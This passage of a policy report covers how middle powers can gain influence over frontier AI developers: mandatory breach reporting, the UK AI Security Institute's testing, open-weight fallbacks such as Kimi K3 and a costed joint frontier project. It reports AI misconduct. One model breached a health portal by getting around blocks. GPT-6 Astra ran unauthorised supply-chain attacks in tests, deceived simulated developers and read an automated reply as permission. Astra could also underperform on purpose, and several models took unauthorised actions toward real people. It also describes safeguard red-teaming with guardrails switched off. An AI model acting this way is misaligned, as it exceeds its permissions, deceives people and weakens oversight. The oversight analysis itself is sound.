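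OpenAI had reasons to cooperate beyond its Australian sales. Australia is a possible site for training frontier models, and AI companies want it to relax its copyright law so that they can train on books and music. The Australian government has refused and told them to negotiate licences with the owners, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The committee that questioned Kwon about the hack was also hearing evidence on copyright. The government could offer to relax the law somewhat in exchange for stronger safety commitments, but this would be at its artists' expense.

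### Government contracts and data centres

Australia does not appear to have used its own AI purchases as leverage against OpenAI. In May 2026 the Department of Home Affairs had advised agencies that they did not need the most advanced models for cyber defence and should fix basic security first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. If the government believed this advice, it could have threatened to cancel contracts for such models with little to lose, at least in cyber defence.

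Australian agencies probably spend too little to change how a developer trains its models, but their spending could be enough to secure prompt warnings. Suppose they spend $50 million a year with a developer that earns a 40 percent margin, or $20 million in profit. If a staffed notification desk costs $1 million a year, the developer would accept it to avoid even a 10 percent chance of losing the contracts, which is an expected loss of $2 million a year. The notification clause would have to explicitly cover all the company's models, including those still being tested, because an ordinary security clause covers only the product the agency buys. A government could write such terms into its next contract without waiting for parliament, but they would bind only companies that sell to it.

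Data centres could give Australia more influence. According to Information Age, the government wants AI companies to train models in the country because it expects this to bring "access and influence". If OpenAI had run the June test in Sydney, Australian courts could probably have ordered it to produce the records. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the laws planned for 2027 may also tighten oversight of data centres. But the government can supervise training only if companies choose to do it in Australia, and it may hesitate to prosecute a company it is trying to attract.

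### Mandatory reporting

OpenAI was free to decide when to tell Australia about the breach, and it and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report. On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would create one. The recommendation behind the announcement was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government has not said how soon companies would have to report. It planned to publish details of its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce a bill in 2027.

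The planned rules go beyond reporting. A new regulator could impose penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would assess models independently. The government is also considering a duty to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. That duty would apply to the kind of internal testing that led to the Medicare breach. The EU's AI Act may not cover such testing. A company that sells nothing in Australia and has no office there could still ignore the duty, as DeepSeek ignored the Italian regulator.

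A reporting deadline alone would not have given Australia an early warning. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The agent's visit would still have gone unreported for the 54 days before that. A deadline that starts at discovery can also give a company a reason not to look for breaches, so a duty to monitor tests may help more than a short deadline. The government would also have to give companies a contact address that someone checks at night.

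The review proposes protecting companies that report incidents and near misses, much like Australia's existing limits on how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. This conflicts with the proposed criminal offence, because a prompt and honest report could be the best evidence that the company failed to take reasonable steps. With broad protection, the offence will rarely apply to anyone who reports, but if the protection is narrow, company lawyers will want to review every report before it goes out, delaying it. I think Australia should choose broad protection and accept a weaker offence, because the government can't repair a system if it doesn't know the system is vulnerable.

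In October 2026, Britain was also considering mandatory reporting, but only for serious AI incidents. That threshold might have excluded the Medicare breach, whose effects were minor. Australia's recommendation covers any "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", so it would create more paperwork but also produce more reports, including reports of near misses, which the EU's code leaves out.

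OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of a test run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Outside testers like the institute may be the first to notice such an incident, but a law that applied only to developers would not require them to report it.

### Whether publicity and liability come too late

The best evidence that publicity works is that one disclosure quickly led to others. The news about Hugging Face prompted the reviews in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach and Anthropic found its three cases. The time OpenAI took to give warning then fell from 29 days to two, according to Kwon. No court or regulator had ordered the reviews or the faster warning.

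But the quick warning to New South Wales concerned a new hack, so OpenAI's extra precautions had not stopped its models from getting into other people's systems. The company has also been slow to disclose incidents unprompted. It discussed what it calls the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Fortune (2026) reports that in September OpenAI was drafting a voluntary framework for such disclosures, which some safety researchers doubted would be enough. It also reports that the written reasoning of Astra, OpenAI's newer model, reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Developers may therefore miss more incidents, which they could not report even if the law required it.

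Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what the developer is worth. Suppose a developer's tests carry a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so it would make sense to spend up to that much on removing the risk. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, however much damage it does. Its own expected loss is $50 million a year, and liability gives it no reason to spend more. A catastrophe might also leave no working court to hear the case.

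How much this matters depends on whether small accidents come before large ones. An agent that gets around blocks to finish a research task could do much more harm in a hospital or a power grid than in a statistics portal. If a disaster would result from the same failures as the Medicare breach, punishing those failures now is early enough to help prevent it. Other dangers, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, may come without a minor incident for a regulator to investigate first.

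For the penalties to work early, their size should depend on which safeguards failed rather than on the damage done. The Australian proposal does not settle this, because it is unclear whether "harmful conduct" would include a breach as minor as the one in June.

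## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise exchanged for early access

Australia heard about the breach of its Medicare portal 83 days after it happened. Britain, by contrast, often examines new AI models before they go on sale, although no British law entitles it to. Developers allow this because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is good at finding faults in their models and tells them what it finds.

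### What each side provides

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety. The institute is part of the British government. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart, CAISI, will receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth as much.

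Some of the institute's staff come from British intelligence agencies and others from companies such as OpenAI and Google. They know about weapons and cyberattacks as well as AI, and that combination is hard for a developer to hire.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access the company gave in return. From May 2025 the institute tried to get around the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous requests. OpenAI switched off some defences so that the institute could examine others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. Ordinary attackers have none of these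 advantages, so the institute could find weaknesses sooner than they would.

The institute can't demand any of this, and each company decides how much to show it. OpenAI calls the agreement voluntary, and The New York Times reports that AISI has no regulatory power and does not learn how developers train their leading models. The institute does see some work before a release. AISI says it has tested the monitors that developers use to watch their models internally, which brings it closer to the risks of internal deployment than most buying countries get.

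Britain is also an unusual buyer because its government has several other ties to AI developers. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, and the institute expanded its research agreement with the company in December 2025. The institute began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, and the UK government has a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. A developer that cooperates with the institute therefore pleases a government that is also a customer, a research partner and, for Google, a host. Australia or Kenya could hire good testers but could not offer all of these ties.

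Even so, Britain's expertise seems to have got it earlier access than the EU got with its large market. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. No EU agency got the model until June.

### Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated company network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the April test. The institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The testers gave each model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use at most 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

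Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office systems that come first. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

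| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, a gap as wide as three successes against six would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

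Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network, because they had no defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access. But many hospitals and local governments have networks like that, so the finding matters to countries that will never get the model.

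### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its assignment

The Mythos test measured whether a model could carry out an attack when told to. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the institute also tested whether the model would attack targets without permission.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave Astra a security exercise inside a simulation and recorded whether it carried out supply chain attacks on software outside the exercise. In a supply chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that the real target is likely to install. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive simulated developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and sent malicious code to open-source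 projects.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

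AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the 29.2 percent is not an estimate of how often Astra does this for ordinary customers. Astra may also have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI called it "possible" that Astra would attempt the same outside a simulation.

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developer and users intend. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

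Both results can be right, because office coding tasks rarely involve situations in which a model might attack a stranger's software. However, a bank that read only OpenAI's comparison would expect Astra to stay within its assignment more reliably than Sol, and AISI found a situation in which Astra did so less reliably. This is a strong reason for someone other than the developer to design tests. The institute also said that information about earlier incidents had been valuable for assessing the model, so a country that requires companies to report incidents could help improve such tests.

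### Whether the findings changed a release or a safeguard

The clearest changes to safeguards came from the work on biological misuse in 2025. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product and others by changing how it enforced its rules, and it retrained some of its classifiers. In one case the testers found ways to get harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's settings to block them.

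By the end of the work, breaking through all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger, though OpenAI chose which details to publish. The improvements applied to the products themselves, so they also protected people in countries that had no part in the testing.

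No AISI finding has clearly delayed or stopped a release. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, when Anthropic had already decided not to sell it to the public. The company may have seen some of the results earlier, but it gave its own assessment of the model as the reason for the decision. OpenAI probably knew about the supply chain attacks when it began releasing Astra on 3 September, because AISI had tested the model before then. In the system card, OpenAI attributes Astra's stricter safeguards to its own finding about the model's hacking ability and to the Hugging Face incident.

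The same thing happened with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December AISI reported that the model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI had put the model on sale two weeks earlier. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

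The December test helped the people who defend computer networks. The prime minister saw the results before publication, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. A hospital in Nairobi can follow that advice too, but the British government saw the results sooner and knows more of the details.

### Access on the developer's terms

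A tester that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to soften its findings. The institute's staff also have ties to the industry. Its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chair was an early investor in Anthropic, though he sold his stake after joining the institute.

AISI's published findings seem tough on AI companies. It has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it tested, and OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra around the time of its critical report on GPT-6 Astra or soon afterwards. But The New York Times reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders can't tell whether it has withheld worse findings. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of a jailbreak would help anyone who wanted to use it. But the institute and a company could agree in advance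 which figures the institute will publish and when, so that the company could not bargain over them after seeing the results.

So far the US government has threatened the institute's access more than any developer has. Britain lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June even though the institute had worked on its safeguards, and until October the US government was asking developers not to share new models with the institute before release. The institute's good work did not prevent either decision, although it may have helped with the reversal.

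Britain could respond by withholding its testers, but this would be a weak threat. OpenAI could turn to CAISI or to private firms, which would probably know less about weapons but could do much of the other work. Britain would lose its early access to the models and could not easily replace it.

### What smaller states can copy

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes. A small country can start cheaply, because AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and has published part of the research tools behind its tests. AISI staff below senior level earn at most £145,000 a year, so ten people on that salary would cost £1.45 million a year, before computing and offices.

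Running a test takes few resources compared with designing one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cybersecurity test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which typically cost $168 each, or around $2,000 in total. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that no human defenders were working against them. Even with these caveats, the test was out of date much sooner than AISI had planned.

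A country with ten testers should borrow Britain's simulated networks for testing AI models rather than build its own. Lending them is risky for Britain, because a test loses its value if a copy leaks and a developer trains a model on it. Britain might therefore prefer to run the test itself and let the other country's staff watch.

The testers also have to keep the models contained. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 actions that the institute had not authorised, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI says some of these actions were directed at real people and organisations. The models had access to the open internet, and OpenAI reports that nobody had told them explicitly how they could use it. AISI named this as a possible contributing cause and has since tightened its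 security. A new institute with a fiftieth of AISI's budget should probably begin with tests that need no internet connection.

### What institutes can share

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects many of these institutes, and Kenya was a founding member in 2024. In an exercise led by Singapore, Japan, Kenya and other members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili. They did not need the developers' permission, and the Nairobi hospital could use the results when choosing a model. In 2025, another exercise tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or create cybersecurity threats. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on good testing practice.

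None of this gives members early access to closed models. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States did cover sharing access to models, but its newer agreements with other countries cover less. In May 2026, for example, the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on testing methods and to share research findings.

Britain and Norway signed a joint statement on 12 November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* says that AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, will explore sharing good practice in security and testing, and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and the cooperation depends on available resources. It does not promise to give Norway any model, and Britain probably could not pass one on without the developer's consent.

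Norway could still benefit a good deal from what AISI learns. If AISI found in October that a model due in November could break into a common type of hospital network, Norwegian hospitals could repair their networks before the release. They would need to know which weakness to fix, but would not need access to the model. A binding agreement could require Britain to send such warnings within a set number of days, if its contracts with developers allowed it.

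Britain may soon have a chance to propose this more widely. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and urges it to lead coordination among middle powers on AI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

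Embedded evaluators could see things that AISI usually cannot, such as how a model behaves during training or how a company uses it before release. How much they would see depends on the terms of their access. An evaluator who can read the logs of every large training run has a much better chance of noticing an escape than one who only attends a weekly meeting.

Both commitments are voluntary, so the companies can choose the evaluators unless a law or contract gives someone else that power. OpenAI kept a similar choice when it promised to let "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" test Astra. Neither pledge gives Kenya or Australia a right to nominate evaluators.

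American export rules could also make it harder for a foreign government to send its own specialist. After an order like the one in June, an Australian evaluator in San Francisco would lose access overnight, while American colleagues would keep theirs.

Buying countries might do better to ask for the evaluators' reports. They could make a summary of each report a condition of their government contracts and ask the international network to propose some of the evaluators. Once the evaluators had written the full report, providing a summary would take the developer little extra work. If the summary covered unreleased models as well as those on sale, buyers would get information about models before release, when it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies.

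### A third country as referee

Some advocates of middle-power diplomacy want trusted countries to check the claims that the United States and China make to each other. Suppose each rival gains 10 if both hold back a dangerous kind of model, but loses 30 if it holds back while the other cheats. Holding back is then worthwhile for a side only if it is more than 75 percent confident that the other is doing the same. A referee could therefore make an agreement possible by raising each side's confidence from 60 to 80 percent, but not by raising it from 20 to 40 percent.

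Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that South Korea, Singapore and India are well placed for this kind of role. Tran reasons that even someone with all of a model's parameters may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer, and that different methods of explaining the same answer can contradict each other. Governments therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures, much as drug regulators approve a medicine based on trials without fully understanding how it works. Since the two great powers can't credibly verify each other's abilities or promises, Tran concludes that a capable country with trusted institutions could certify and mediate between them.

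The three case studies give only indirect support. South Korea, which sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024, won temporary American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. Singapore wrote a framework for governing AI in 2019 that industry groups adopted as a template. India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to make development more prominent in international discussions of AI. These countries gained time or influenced rules, but none of them checked a claim about a frontier model for both the United States and China. Tran calls the study an initial exploration and does not claim a full causal theory.

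The difficulty of the job would depend on the claim.

| What one rival claims | What the referee would have to examine | What the rival could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| A model lacks a dangerous ability | The model with its safeguards removed | A stronger version of the model |
| It has trained no model above an agreed size | Data-centre records and the chips themselves | Chips at an undeclared site |
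| It monitors its unreleased models | The monitoring system and its logs | Work on computers outside that system |

The first claim looks easiest to check, because AISI already does this kind of testing. But its two sets of results for Mythos Preview show that a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. A rival could also train its model to do badly on purpose. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to. A referee would have to deal with a government that might be trying to deceive it, whereas the companies AISI tests mostly want to find their own faults.

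Both rivals would have to consent, and either could withdraw. Each would worry that the referee might leak its secrets to the other, or that a model might escape during the inspection. They would also doubt the referee's neutrality, because either could punish it for an unwelcome finding. For example, South Korea's waivers depended on the US government, which signalled in 2025 that it might revoke them, and China buys a large share of Korean chips. Singapore hosts data centres for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and now needs American licences for advanced chips.

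A country such as Singapore that wanted to act as a neutral tester could begin with models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones. AISI and CAISI jointly tested one Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, but Beijing has little reason to treat two Western governments as neutral. If Singapore published its methods along with its results, American and Chinese researchers could repeat the tests and check whether it had favoured either side.

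## Kimi K3 and plans for a shared frontier project: having something to fall back on

Singapore can test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission because the developer has published it. For the same reason, a country can keep its own copy running if Washington cuts off American models, as it did in June 2026. This fallback is cheap, though the model is somewhat worse than the best closed ones. After the June shutdown, the policy writer Anton Leicht estimated that it would cost middle powers about $500 billion to build their own frontier developer.

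### What a fallback is worth in a negotiation

A buyer should give up no more to keep a model than it would lose without access to it. The invented country gains a net $900 million a year from the models it buys, so if it had no alternative, its government should accept unwelcome terms costing almost that much rather than lose access. If a substitute gave users $1.1 billion of value a year for $300 million, the country would still gain a net $800 million. Switching would cost it only $100 million a year, so it should refuse any terms that cost more than that.

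The substitute also makes the country's own threats more credible. If the hypothetical developer put the chance of exclusion at 80 percent instead of 20 percent, it would accept demands costing up to $192 million a year, up from $48 million. It would still refuse to delay a new model by a week, because the substitute doesn't make the country's market larger.

These gains depend on preparation. If hospitals and banks need two months to switch to the substitute, the country loses $150 million in the meantime. Some users may also have no adequate substitute. A slightly older model can summarise patient files, but a national cyber agency may need the newest one to find flaws before attackers do.

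### Kimi K3's size, licence and cost

The best-known candidate for a fallback in 2026 was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, five weeks after the American shutdown. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. NVIDIA, which offers it as a trial service, describes it as a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 104 billion. This reduces the calculation needed, but the computer must still hold all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory.

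Moonshot published the weights on 27 July under a modified version of the permissive MIT software licence. Users may download the model, change it, train it further and run it on their own machines (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* puts the price of Moonshot's own API at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half what some American competitors charge.

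Running Kimi K3 domestically takes a lot of hardware. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes of memory even in a compressed format, according to Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a cloud company. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 chips, and a buyer would probably use three servers with eight chips each.

At a hypothetical rent of $3 per chip per hour, those 24 chips cost about $630,000 a year. If the hospital in Nairobi sends 10,000 tokens for each file and gets 500 back, a summary costs just under four cents through Moonshot's API. Renting the chips would be cheaper only above about 46,000 files a day, which is too many for one hospital but perhaps not for a national health service.

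A government might pay for its own machines anyway, as insurance. A month without any model would cost the invented country $75 million. If the chance of such a month is 10 percent a year, the country could sensibly spend up to $7.5 million a year on a fallback that prevented the loss. With that money it could rent about 285 chips all year, and hospitals could use them until the fallback was needed.

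### How far open-weight models trail

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but lagged in mathematics and hacking. The best independent evidence on hacking is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American institutes published before the weights came out.

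One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a flaw, and the model tries to turn it into a working attack. Its score reflects how far it gets, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
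|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws it turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |

K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. The assessment was preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

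These results also give a rough measure of the delay. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, reached step 16 of The Last Ones on average in AISI's April test. K3 reached step 17 about five months after that release. Mythos Preview completed the network in April, and K3 did so once about three months later. K3 had not caught up with the leading models in gaining full control of a target.

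Other estimates vary widely. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), the summary of an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts the lag of open models at about four months and says Leicht expects it to grow. In the interview, he says a country with the frontier to itself might realistically have a twelve-month lead.

Moonshot's figures for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, suggest a much shorter delay. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, six weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model scored 65.7 percent on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. However, Moonshot ran these tests itself, and K3 had looked better on popular benchmarks than in the institutes' assessment.

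The lag is probably four to six months for ordinary work and longer for the most advanced hacking. All these figures compare released models. The gap between an open model and whatever OpenAI or Anthropic is using internally must be wider, and nobody outside those companies can measure it.

### What a downloaded model still depends on

Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for a middle power than foreign closed ones, but it still counts relying on them as a form of dependence. A country needs chips to run K3, and most buyers use American ones. The US government cannot recall chips that a hospital already owns, so cutting off the supply would take effect slowly, as the chips wore out or demand outgrew them.

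Updates are a more immediate problem. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, a copy that was five months behind the frontier would be 17 months behind a year later. Licence terms can also change between versions. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro under its own licence, which requires a company to sign an agreement if it sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. That clause would not apply to a ministry running the model for its own hospitals, but it might apply to a national cloud company.

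A new version also needs the Chinese government's tolerance, and for now the signs are favourable. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai audience that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation". He also promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Beijing's municipal government publicised the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Neither the speech nor the publicity commits China to permitting future releases, and China has the same reasons as the United States to hold back a model with dangerous military uses.

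Progress in open models may depend on American companies. The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven results could be a sign of distillation, in which one model learns from the answers of a stronger one. If that is how K3 got so close to the strongest American models, restricting access to them would also slow the Chinese models that buyer countries could fall back on.

### National models and shared computers

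A country that distrusts both suppliers could support a developer of its own, such as Mistral AI in France or Cohere in Canada, though neither has reached the frontier. A domestic model gives the country's government legal authority over the next version. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls a domestic model a more secure route to access than a special relationship with Washington or Beijing, but doubts that a single middle power can afford to catch up.

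The council proposes a club of middle powers that would share the cost and look for different technical approaches, such as AI for robots. Leicht thinks such approaches are worth some money, but that American companies, which have more computers and researchers, would probably find any breakthrough first.

Pooling existing computers would be quicker. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each. Together they could run K3 for millions of people and train useful models for European languages. But scientists already use the public machines, so pooling them would mean stopping some of that research, such as climate simulations. Brookings points out that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, so separate national projects costing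 a few billion dollars won't close the gap with them.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposed a joint frontier project before the June shutdown. The precedents it cites are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments built up to compete with American companies.

### How Leicht reaches $500 billion

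Leicht (2026) gives the most detailed price for a joint project in *The Moonshot*, an essay he wrote within days of the shutdown. He imagines a company that governments would partly own and pay for in advance, but that would be run like an American AI developer. The likely founders would be the EU, Canada and Australia. He would welcome Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would risk their relations with Washington. Members that left could not take their money back.

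| Item, over four years | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Winning over voters: electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and similar | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying roughly half of the members' existing AI industry | 25 |
| Rented chips and government supercomputers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Power stations and grid connections | 10 |
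| Electricity | 3 |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and claims only the right order of magnitude. Some of his smaller figures are off. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years of those salaries come to between $3 billion and $5 billion. His electricity figure looks too low. At $70 per megawatt-hour, power for data centres drawing five gigawatts would cost $3 billion a year, so his budget would cover only about one year at full load.

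Both errors are small compared with the cost of the chips, and delay could cost more than both. Using a model of data-centre finances, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. If the cost per megawatt were the same for five gigawatts, a year's delay would cost at least $25 billion.

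The EU, Canada and Australia have roughly 520 million people, so $500 billion is about $240 per person a year for four years. Leicht compares the total with Germany's special debt packages. Rich countries could raise the money, but their finance ministers would be borrowing it for a product with no certain customers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht said waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be scarcer and the American developers further ahead. By that estimate, the price in December 2026 is already about $600 billion. Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen.

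### Chips without American consent

Each of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips is more than twice as fast as an H100, so 3 million of them would equal over 6 million H100s, more than three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. No likely member of the project makes such a chip. Companies in France, Canada or Australia don't normally need a licence to buy them from Nvidia, but the Commerce Department could require one with a single letter, as it did for Anthropic's models.

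The alternatives are poor. Huawei makes only a small fraction as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and Chinese customers want what it makes. The members could design their own chip, perhaps using RISC-V, an open standard for a processor's basic instructions. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* mentions RISC-V as a way out. But TSMC or Samsung would still have to make the chip, using American tools and software, so Washington could extend its foreign direct product rule to cover it.

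The members therefore cannot get chips on this scale against American wishes. Leicht plans to make it easier for Washington to allow the sales than to stop them. If the United States blocked chips for the project, members would restrict supplies of EUV machines, raw materials and, if Japan and South Korea had joined, memory chips. He calls this a "coercion shield". It is partly aimed at Nvidia, which needs those supplies, wants more customers and has influence in the White House.

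This asks less of Washington than the safety demands in the Dutch example, so it is more likely to succeed. But the US could retaliate in the same ways, from imposing tariffs to withholding the light source for ASML's machines. Without South Korea, the shield would also lack most of the memory. guywj proposes that the countries first pool their supplies and bargain for access to American models. If the coalition broke up over that, its members would have learned, before spending $500 billion, that it couldn't survive American pressure.

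Leicht also counts on the Americans not taking the project seriously until many of the chips have arrived. Suppose Nvidia delivers them evenly over four years and Washington stops the deliveries after 18 months. The members would have about 1.1 million chips, which is more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025 but far too little to compete in 2028. They could still train a good second-rank model and run it without anyone's permission, but they would have paid a lot for what amounts to a better version of Kimi K3.

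### What Galileo shows

Woodward and Rogoyski cite Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, as an example of a successful escape from dependence. European governments approved it in 2002 over American objections. Two years later, Europe and the United States agreed on a signal design that let American forces jam Galileo without disrupting their own military signal. Private investors were supposed to pay much of the cost, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over. The first services began in December 2016.

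Europe's Galileo navigation system did not have to be better than GPS to be useful. Most phones now use both, so few people noticed when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019. European governments can likewise fall back on Galileo if the American signal disappears. A shared AI model could be a similar backup for hospitals and tax offices, provided their software could switch between models.

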